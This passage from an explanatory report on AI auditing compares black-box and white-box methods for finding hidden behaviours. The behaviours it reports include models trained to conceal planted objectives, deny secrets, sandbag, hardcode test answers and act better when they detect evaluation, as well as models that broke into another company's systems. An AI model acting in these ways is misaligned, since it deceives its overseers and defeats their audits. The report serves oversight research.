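Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the model's preferred answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model had been less confident of the right answer, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

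With this kind of redundancy, an auditor who can change only some neurons might find a subset that controls the answer and mistake it for the whole mechanism. The auditor might also wrongly conclude that a group of neurons plays no part, because removing the group may have little effect if unseen neurons can do the same job.

### What interventions can settle

Intervening is still the most direct way to tell a cause from a by-product. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues stimulated neurons in the motor cortex of primates. Fitted models with unrestricted connections did not readily predict the response, but models with low-rank connections captured how quickly activity returned to its usual patterns. It is still unclear how precisely an experimenter must target the stimulation to tell a line attractor from a feedforward chain.

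An intervention's effect also depends on the values it puts in. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a model name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that they carried information about the particular country. An auditor who could only set units to zero would not have discovered this.

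In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (November 2026) simulated three circuits that might underlie decisions. One settles to a single resting state, another is a line attractor, and the third has two stable states, one for each choice. Without interventions, such circuits can produce indistinguishable recordings. With interventions, a nonlinear model recovered the behaviour of all three. A linear model failed on the circuit with two stable states even with interventions, because it was too simple to represent the true dynamics.

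In further simulations of the circuit with two stable states, the accuracy of the recovered latent variables rose from close to chance with no interventions to nearly perfect with about 600. Varying the strength of the interventions helped more than varying their timing.

The models reconstructed the recordings almost perfectly throughout, even when the latent variables were wrong. How well a model could predict a whole recording from its starting state was a better guide to whether those variables were right. An auditor who fits a model to activations should therefore judge it by such predictions and by its response to new interventions.

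### Recordings with some channels masked

Tolle and colleagues also proved when recordings are enough to determine the dynamics of latent variables, even if some channels are missing some of the time. Their basic theorem assumes that:

- the next latent state is a smooth function of the current one, plus Gaussian noise that has a fixed covariance and affects every direction;
- at one or more points, that function responds to a small change in any direction of the state;
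- the recorded channels, apart from measurement noise, determine the latent state uniquely and smoothly;
- the measurement noise is of a known kind that does not destroy information, such as additive Gaussian noise.

When some channels are masked, the observer must also know which ones, and the choice of channels to mask must not depend on the latent state. The recordings for each mask must include periods without an intervention. The channels that each mask leaves visible must still determine the latent state, and so must the channels that any two masks both leave visible.

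Under these conditions, if two models have the same number of latent variables and imply exactly the same distribution of recordings, their latent states x and x̂ are related by an affine map, x̂ = Mx + c, where M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The map is the same for every mask.

The affine map preserves much of the dynamics. In a linear system, for example, it leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so a line attractor could not be mistaken for a feedforward chain. But M can mix the variables. One model might use x₁ and x₂ while another uses their sum and difference, and which variable drives which would then differ between the two models.

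Interventions can remove this remaining ambiguity, but they must set chosen latent variables from outside, so that those variables no longer depend on the past. Under the theory, all the variables are determined up to their order, scale and offset if, for every pair of variables, some intervention affects exactly one of them, and if the latent state can take any value, with or without an intervention.

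The theorem is consistent with the results of Qian and colleagues. Their feedforward chain has a 500-dimensional state, which 25 observed units cannot determine, and the fitted model had five latent variables instead of 500.

Tolle and colleagues applied the method, with 25 latent variables, to recordings from 99 electrode contacts in the brain of one person with epilepsy. In each trial, they masked the two contacts used for stimulation, so any two masks left at least 95 contacts in common. They consider it unlikely that the masked contacts held information missing from all the others, but this is an assumption. An auditor who can see only a tenth of a layer would have to make a much stronger assumption about the rest.

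### What a wiring diagram adds

Knowing which connections exist can rule out wrong mechanisms, even if the strengths of those connections are unknown. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, February 2026) tested this on a simulated larval zebrafish that swims in response to moving patterns. An AI system wrote and refined programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the fish's simulated brain.

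The best program was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on familiar types of motion, but its accuracy fell sharply on a new type. It had made little use of the real input from one brain area to the next and had relied instead on feedback within the second area that did not exist.

The researchers then gave the system a partial wiring diagram that listed the connections but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best program now recovered the right pattern of excitation and inhibition and did much better on the new type of motion. Its error in the connections was less than a thirtieth of the earlier program's.

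All 36 units were visible in this study, so it does not show that a wiring diagram can compensate for missing units. But when Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input, it predicted activity less accurately than a simple baseline that used average past activity. An observer who could not see the visual input and ranked models by accuracy would have rejected the correct one.

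### Which results apply to a transformer

A single pass through a transformer has no loops, so an activation cannot affect earlier layers or earlier tokens. An auditor who finds a causal connection between two activations therefore knows which one affects the other, whereas a neuroscientist studying a recurrent circuit often does not.

Hidden common causes are still a problem, and they arise easily through the residual stream. If a unit in layer 10 adds a value to the stream, units in layers 11 and 12 can both read it. The stream then corresponds to D in the opening example. Activations in layer 11 may perfectly predict those in layer 12 without affecting them.

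The formula for distorted connections also carries over wherever one set of activations is a linear function of another. Take the earlier split of Wh into an observed part, W₁h₁, and an unobserved part, W₂h₂. Estimating the weights from the observed units alone gives

Ŵ = W₁ + W₂S₂₁S₁₁⁻¹

where S₁₁ is the covariance of the observed units and S₂₁ is the covariance between unobserved and observed units. If an observed unit has a true weight of 0, but an unobserved unit with a weight of 1 has the same variance and a correlation of 0.8 with it, the auditor will estimate a weight of 0.8. In the running example, 3,696 unobserved units could contribute errors like this.

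Running more prompts of the same kind would not reduce the error, but changing the kind of prompt might reveal it, because the model's weights are fixed while the correlations between units depend on the prompts. If the estimated weight is 0.8 on questions about dates and 0.2 on computer code, at least one estimate is wrong. An estimate that stays stable across different kinds of prompts is more reassuring, but it could still be wrong if the same hidden correlation is present in all of them.

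An attractor requires the same rule to act repeatedly, so spurious attractors are not a direct concern within a single pass. But an auditor could infer one by treating the layers, which form a feedforward chain, as time steps and fitting a single repeated rule to a few units. The risk is greater when a model generates text, because each new token becomes part of the next input. If an activation seems to persist over many tokens, the model may be maintaining it, or attention may be retrieving information from the same earlier word each time.

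The theorem by Tolle and colleagues does not apply directly to a single pass. It assumes Gaussian noise at every step and one rule for all steps, but a transformer's layers add no noise and each has its own weights. It also requires that the observed channels determine the latent state, which they would not if part of a computation left no trace in the units an auditor sees.

Some remedies work better in a transformer than in a brain. An auditor with permission to intervene can set activations to exact values and rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged. Combining recordings is also easier. If a developer gives access to 400 units one week and another 400 the next, the auditor can use the same prompts both times and combine the results in one table. The two sets don't have to overlap, although a few shared units would confirm that the model had not changed. If the prompts differ,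 the auditor needs enough shared units to relate the two recordings.

A transformer's architecture is less informative than the zebrafish's wiring diagram, because each part of a layer can usually read from every unit of the residual stream. The weights are much more useful, because the auditor would not have to estimate W₁ and W₂, although h₂ would still be missing.

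## What audits with different levels of access have found

An auditor with white-box access can do everything an auditor with black-box access can, so the extra access cannot lower the best result an auditor could achieve. But it may raise that result only slightly, and a real auditor can use the extra information badly. Researchers have tested how much the extra access helps by planting behaviours in models and comparing how often auditors with different tools find them.

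### The case against black-box audits

When *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* appeared in 2024, outside auditors of leading models could usually do little more than send queries. The paper argues that auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they choose prompts that seem relevant and can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answers.

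White-box access was meant to fill these gaps. Gradients measure how a slight change to an input or activation would change the output. Auditors can use them to search for harmful inputs far more efficiently than by trial and error. Training the model further on a few examples can reveal dormant abilities. Queries can only reveal failures, but studying the model's internals may also provide evidence that a failure will not occur.

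The paper illustrates this last premise with sycophancy. If no classifier could detect from a model's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, this would be strong evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor will rarely get this result, because a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly has that information in its activations, whether or not it adapts its answers.

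The premises about inputs and gradients are sound as claims about what is possible, but they don't establish how much an auditor gains. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, derived an upper limit for an auditor who has to predict a model's yes-or-no answers to new inputs. The auditor already has some of the model's earlier answers and any explanation it gave. Adding the output of a white-box tool raises the best achievable accuracy by at most

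√(I/2)

where I is the information that the tool's output provides about the new answer beyond what the auditor already has. If I is 0.02 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the outputs already show adds nothing.

They then trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car given ten of its features. An auditing program based on two other language models saw ten of a model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and predicted the rest:

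| Information added to the ten answers | Model trained to give no explanation | Model trained to explain its true rule | Model trained to give a false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, based on gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

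The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to a middle layer, to see which tokens already score highest there. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Neither method helped identify which features of the car decided the answer. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which feature was being scored, not on whether it decided the answer, and the sparse autoencoder scores were no better than guessing. Gradients did identify the deciding features, and their advantage grew to about 10 points with three answers instead of ten. An auditor can't compute gradients from recorded activations alone, so this result supports giving auditors more than recordings.

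### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested 13 sets of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most tests had one extra tool. At the end of each test, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

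With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. In each, another language model wrote many varied prompts, and the audited model continued a piece of raw text (58.0%), wrote the user's next message (53.2%) or completed a reply that the tool had begun (51.6%). When the same techniques were used without the prompt-writing model, the agent succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, partly because it rarely used them well, so the improvement came from better use of black-box access rather than from more access.

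The five white-box tools included the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two used steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the model's replies. The average effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model:

| How they planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to reveal it | Success with white-box tools |
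|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Imitating discreet replies | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone |
| Example conversations | Imitating discreet replies | About 34%, the same as with chat alone |
| Documents describing it | Also penalising revealing replies | 3.5 points lower than with chat alone |
| Example conversations | Also penalising revealing replies | 3.8 points lower than with chat alone |

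One training method used 40,000 invented reports of evaluations in which a fictional model had shown the behaviour. A model trained on these reports has learned a description of its own behaviour, which probably makes the behaviour easier to find. Prompting these models to continue raw text worked especially well, succeeding 86.6% of the time when they had learned discretion only by imitating discreet replies. The other method used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour without describing it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

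Even the favourable result of 6.7 points comes from just 14 models. The benchmark also measures only detection, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. It therefore can't test the 2024 claim that white-box access gives better evidence that a behaviour is absent.

Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditing agent failed to use. One model hardcoded test answers instead of solving programming problems. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming in it, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code. Steering towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them. In one favourable case, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, up from 1. It detected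 the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

### How planting a behaviour affects the audit

Two models can show the same behaviour equally often and still differ greatly in how easy they are to audit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 models of about a billion parameters to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched how often each version of a quirk appeared. An investigator who read only the models' replies to unrelated prompts learned almost nothing about most of the quirks. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, so the activations contained information that those replies did not show.

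That figure fell to 16.3% for models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's replies. The best results also generally required comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was planted, which an outside auditor often doesn't have.

Audit results also depend on which behaviour the auditor is looking for. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted biases in clinical reasoning. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find a racial bias, but steering towards honesty made an age bias harder to find. Audits without white-box tools did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

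### Eliciting secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions written in an encoded form, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the techniques compared as follows:

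| Technique | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning the model's reply, or having it write the user's turn | Little success | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Reading activations with the logit lens or sparse autoencoders | Little success | Some improvement | Some improvement |
| Adding noise to activations | Little success | Little success | Little success |

A model can refuse to answer a direct question about its secret without using the secret, so the secret may be absent from the activations. On ordinary prompts, where the secret affects the answer, reading activations helped considerably in most cases. An auditor with access to every activation can therefore still miss the secret by recording activations on the wrong prompts.

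In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations, which made white-box techniques look unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. They later corrected this.

The successful black-box techniques require the auditor to write the start of the model's reply or get the model to continue the user's message, and an ordinary chat window allows neither. Two auditors with "black-box access" may therefore have very different chances of success.

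### Games with human auditors

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scores replies during training. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model in an auditing game. Three teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, and the teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders. The game showed that people can uncover a planted objective without knowing beforehand what it is. But with four teams and one model, it could not separate the effect of access from the effect of the teams' skill.

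A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was harder for the auditors. A single team had to identify which of ten models deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough. Probes and sparse autoencoders looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming. The paper warns that these later results are not strong evidence that the team would have won with these tools.

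### Behaviours nobody planted

A planted quirk can stand out in the activations because it has nothing to do with the prompt. The causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the prompt itself, which makes them harder to single out. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary behaviour by editing prompts and rerunning the model. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30.

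Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone. The same was true for two audited models, and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. One tool describes activations in words. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

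This fits the distinction between decoding information and establishing a mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues do not settle whether recorded activations are insufficient for finding causes or the tools are too weak. They also excluded interventions from their test because rerunning the model with a changed prompt or changed activations would largely reveal the answer.

### When a probe finds more than the model reports

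Probes for evaluation awareness provide evidence in favour of access to activations. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested whether 11 open models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. Manek built a probe from 203 pairs of prompts, tested it on 400 other items, and asked each model to classify the same items itself. These are six of the results:

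| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked | Usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.492 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 | 100% |

The Llama model has the largest gap, but it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items, so it may simply have been bad at following the instructions. The two small Qwen models are better evidence, because they always gave a usable answer and still did no better than guessing.

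AUROC and accuracy are different measures, but if the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed, with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to an accuracy of about 72% at the best threshold. For the small Qwen models, the probe would then be far more accurate than the models' own answers. For Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation gives about 69%, so asking the model worked better than the probe.

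The probe scores are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the layer that scored best on the test items. The probes may also have detected differences in wording, as any probe can. Even so, an auditor who only asks a model whether it is being tested can miss information that is easy to read from its activations.

### A clinical audit by queries alone

Queries alone are nearly enough to audit some models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients from 25 clinical variables. They then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using a tool that returned only predictions. It was not told which models had flaws.

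GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest planted reversal of a known risk factor. A script the researchers wrote to find these kinds of flaw caught all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, while 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing the program could find in the model.

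The white-box comparison covered only the two neural networks without planted flaws, so it didn't test whether access to the weights helps find flaws. GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula to approximate each model, and the formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in predictions with access to the weights and 94.7% without it. Liu and Yang's earlier simulation study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), is more informative about finding flaws. On simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights, GPT-6 Astra found every planted relationship it was tested on, with or without access to the weights, as long as it could run calculations.

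These results do not carry over easily to language models. A clinical model with 25 inputs is a fairly simple function, and an auditor can test it on almost any combination of inputs. The underestimated groups each contained 6% to 13% of the patients, so a random sample of a hundred patients would probably include several from each group. But if a language model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, an auditor needs about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once.

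*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested such a behaviour, a planted loyalty to a particular party that the model shows only under a certain condition. Five black-box techniques detected the loyalty only when the auditor knew which party it favoured. Knowing the condition alone was not enough. The 2024 argument about untested inputs therefore still holds for narrow behaviours in language models.

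### Separating access from tools

When an agent does worse with a white-box tool than with chat alone, the problem is with the tool or the agent, since the agent could have ignored the tool. The disappointing results in these audits are therefore evidence about present methods, and only weak evidence about the value of activations. Barez and colleagues likewise treat making such tools useful to auditing agents as an open problem.

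The tests also used only part of what white-box access allows. AuditBench applied the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens to one layer of an 80-layer model, using 50 generic prompts that may not have triggered the behaviour. The language-model audits above did not include extensive gradient-based searches for harmful inputs or further training to reveal dormant abilities, although the 2024 paper relied on both.

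The successes may also overstate how well the tools work, because many come from models in which a behaviour was planted with narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces. On present evidence, a good black-box interface and a well-designed set of prompts often help an auditor more than current tools for reading activations. Activations can still contain information that a model's answers omit, as they did in the small Qwen models.

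None of these audits varied the share of units the auditor could see. An experiment could test this with models that have 4,096 units per layer, such as the Llama 3.1 8B versions with clinical biases. Auditors would get the outputs alone, or the outputs plus 41, 410 or all 4,096 units of the same layers, with the same prompts and budget each time. The researchers would draw several random sets of units for each model, because a single set could miss the units that carry a behaviour. If 45 units carried it, a random set of 41 would miss all of them 64% of the time, and a set of 410 would miss them about 1% of the time.

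Some of the models should have no planted behaviour, so that the researchers can measure false alarms. In the others, the researchers should plant each behaviour in several ways at matched strength. Existing sparse autoencoders and activation oracles are built to take a complete activation vector, so the researchers would have to retrain them for each share of units. Otherwise, a poor result with 41 units might only mean that the tool could not handle missing values.

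The experiment would also have to be large. Detecting a rise in success from 40% to 47% with 80% probability takes about 780 independent audits per condition. Repeated audits of one model aren't independent. In the clinical study, the three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so the 72 runs provided only as much information as 24.

To tell whether an audit fails because of limited access or inadequate tools, the researchers could train a probe for each planted behaviour, using labels the auditors don't have. If the probe succeeds with 410 units and the auditors fail, the information was available and their methods were inadequate. If the probe succeeds only with all 4,096, the 410 units lacked information it needed. If it fails even with all of them, the researchers should try another layer or other prompts.

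## Arranging access and reporting what it supports

Researchers who train their own models can show test auditors any share of the units, but an auditor of a commercial model gets only what the developer agrees to provide. In late 2026 the largest developers began giving outsiders much more access than before, mainly to training records, monitoring systems and staff. An auditor who wants activations still has to request them, in enough detail that an uninformative sample would not satisfy the request.

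### What outside evaluators get in late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) presents this access as a substitute for full publication, because some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, on its hardware. Their access to internal tools is roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. The terms don't specify whether METR can access activations, so that depends on what the risk-assessment team can record.

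OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the general list of what they may receive: model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff. Activations are not on that list, and only one of the four descriptions mentions model internals:

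| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems | Not listed |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Model internals" | Almost certainly |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, monitoring records | Not listed |
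| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts | Not listed |

Goodfire, the assessor most likely to work with activations, will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. The public will therefore hear less from Goodfire than from the other assessors.

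NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see.

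Working inside a company does not guarantee complete data either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days on site but could not query the model involved, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

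### What European rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. Those who sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with "appropriate" access. The Code allows this to mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods, without specifying what any of these involves. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to fill the gap:

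| Level | Model access | Information about the model | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box, which can include activations | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative |

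The match between levels and standards is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change. They count the time allowed as a separate part of access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Code is more explicit about developers' own evaluators. Under the Code, adequate access for them includes activations, gradients and logits where appropriate, as the evaluator Apollo Research points out in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Apollo Research argues that if a developer's internal tests relied on a form of access, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the developer can show that those evaluators don't need it.

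### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research bases its argument on evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. When researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators can't make these edits through an ordinary black-box interface.

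Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect evaluation awareness. Anthropic used probes and a tool that describes activations in words to look for it in its model Claude Mythos Preview. It found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. The real size of this gap depends on the tools' false-alarm rate, since a rate of 5% would account for most of it. The o3 experiment is stronger evidence because it measured a change in behaviour, but it supports access to editable reasoning more directly than access to activations.

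Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive at least the model's raw reasoning, its intermediate activations, the ability to train it further, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to steer activations to make a model treat a test as real use if the developer does so. Apollo Research wants the EU to count this as state-of-the-art access. Under the levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, however, further training and steering are white-box access, which falls under the "more innovative" standard. Regulators would have to decide which standard applies before an evaluator could rely on getting this access.

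The proposal doesn't specify which layers, how many units or which prompts. A developer could provide 40 units from one layer and truthfully report that it had shared intermediate activations.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry that outside access could lead to stolen weights, leaked trade secrets or tampering. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could work out a model's hidden dimension from its log-probabilities or learn how to get past its safety filters. Someone could also steal an evaluator's login and use it to copy weights or insert a backdoor. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

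Other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, supervised rooms and limits on changing jobs. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Charnock and Williams's group argues in its September paper that, with strong enough restrictions, embedded evaluators could pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

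The objections also apply much more to some requests than to others. In the running example, 400 units on 1,000 prompts come to 400,000 numbers, or 0.8 megabytes at two bytes each. The weights of a model with seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes. The recordings are far too small to contain the weights, and an auditor who receives only recordings can't tamper with anything. The recordings could still reveal the layer's width, and a much larger set could help a competitor train a copy of the model.

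Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, offer a way to make such distinctions systematically. Their report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support. It sets six types of access, including queries, model internals and training data, against seven risks:

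- model theft
- capability reconstruction, in which someone rebuilds a model's abilities without taking its weights
- model manipulation
- bypassing of safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

The report rates the severity of each combination and assigns countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. An auditor can use this list to ask which risk a developer means to prevent by refusing access. Fear of manipulation is a good reason to refuse interventions on a live system, but not to refuse recordings.

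Developers may also fear embarrassing findings. As one possible remedy, Charnock, Williams and colleagues list an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause would make the published audits a biased sample, because developers would have most reason to withdraw from audits that went badly.

### One activation query through a secure system

In early 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet feasible. A year later, METR carried out the first embedded assessment, placing one staff member at Anthropic for three weeks. On-site work therefore became practical before remote systems for reading activations did.

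Those remote systems depend on confidential computing. The processor keeps a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and it can produce a signed statement of which program is running there. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, combines this hardware with a standard interface for reading a model's internal signals and a checkpoint that limits what leaves. *TRUCE* (2024) describes the encryption steps for ordinary benchmarks. With the two designs combined, the running example's query could go as follows:

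1. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will answer queries and on the rules for what may leave. Both keep the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The hardware starts the program and signs a statement that includes the hash. Both parties check it before sending anything.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the 1,000 prompts, using a key that only the protected area can undo. The program decrypts both there and computes a hash of the weights.
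4. The auditor asks for 400 listed units of the residual stream after layer 16, at the last token of each prompt.
5. The interface checks that the rules allow this query, runs the model on each prompt and copies the 400 values.
6. The checkpoint confirms that the table stays within the agreed limit of 400,000 numbers, and adds the query to a log.
7. The auditor receives the table and a signed receipt with the hashes of the program and the weights.

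The auditor never sees the weights. The developer never sees the prompts, so it can't train the model to do well on them.

The program could read the whole layer even if the data it can send out is limited. For example, the auditor could have it train a probe on all 4,096 units and release only one score per prompt, which would be 1,000 numbers instead of 400,000. But the auditor would have to specify each analysis in advance, and couldn't look through the activations for anything unexpected.

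Parts of this system already work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which each party could approve or refuse every computation. They used the small public model GPT-2 as a stand-in and ran the evaluation in under two hours. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first such test of a proprietary model close to the leading ones. The main delay came from legal agreements and code review, no longer from hardware.

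The interface for activations is less advanced. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* considers the hardware ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface it describes. The largest models also need many machines working together, which *Double Blind Evals* names as the next step. And both parties must trust the manufacturer. Outsiders can't independently reproduce the exact system software used in the *Double Blind Evals* test, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current hardware resists deliberate attack.

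### Writing the request

Suppose the auditor in the running example wants to know whether a layer contains information about whether a prompt is a test. The request could look like this:

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Model | The released version, at the numerical precision that customers get |
| Layer | Residual stream after layer 16 of 32 |
| Positions | The last token of the prompt, and the average over all its tokens |
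| Units | 400 random units, and 400 random mixtures of all 4,096 units |
| Random draw | By both parties together, after the developer commits to the weights, with no second draw |
| Prompts | 1,000, half of them tests: 400 to train the probe and 600 to evaluate it |
| Interventions | None |
| Identity of the model | A hash of the weights, and a comparison with the public service |
| Follow-up | All 4,096 units after layers 16 and 24 if the probe fails, or a written reason for refusing |

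The request includes mixtures because a random tenth of the units would probably miss a property that only one or two units carry. The requested data comes to 1.6 million numbers, or 3.2 megabytes, with 800 values at each of two positions. If the layer's width is secret, the developer could provide only the mixtures, since no one can infer the width from the number of mixtures.

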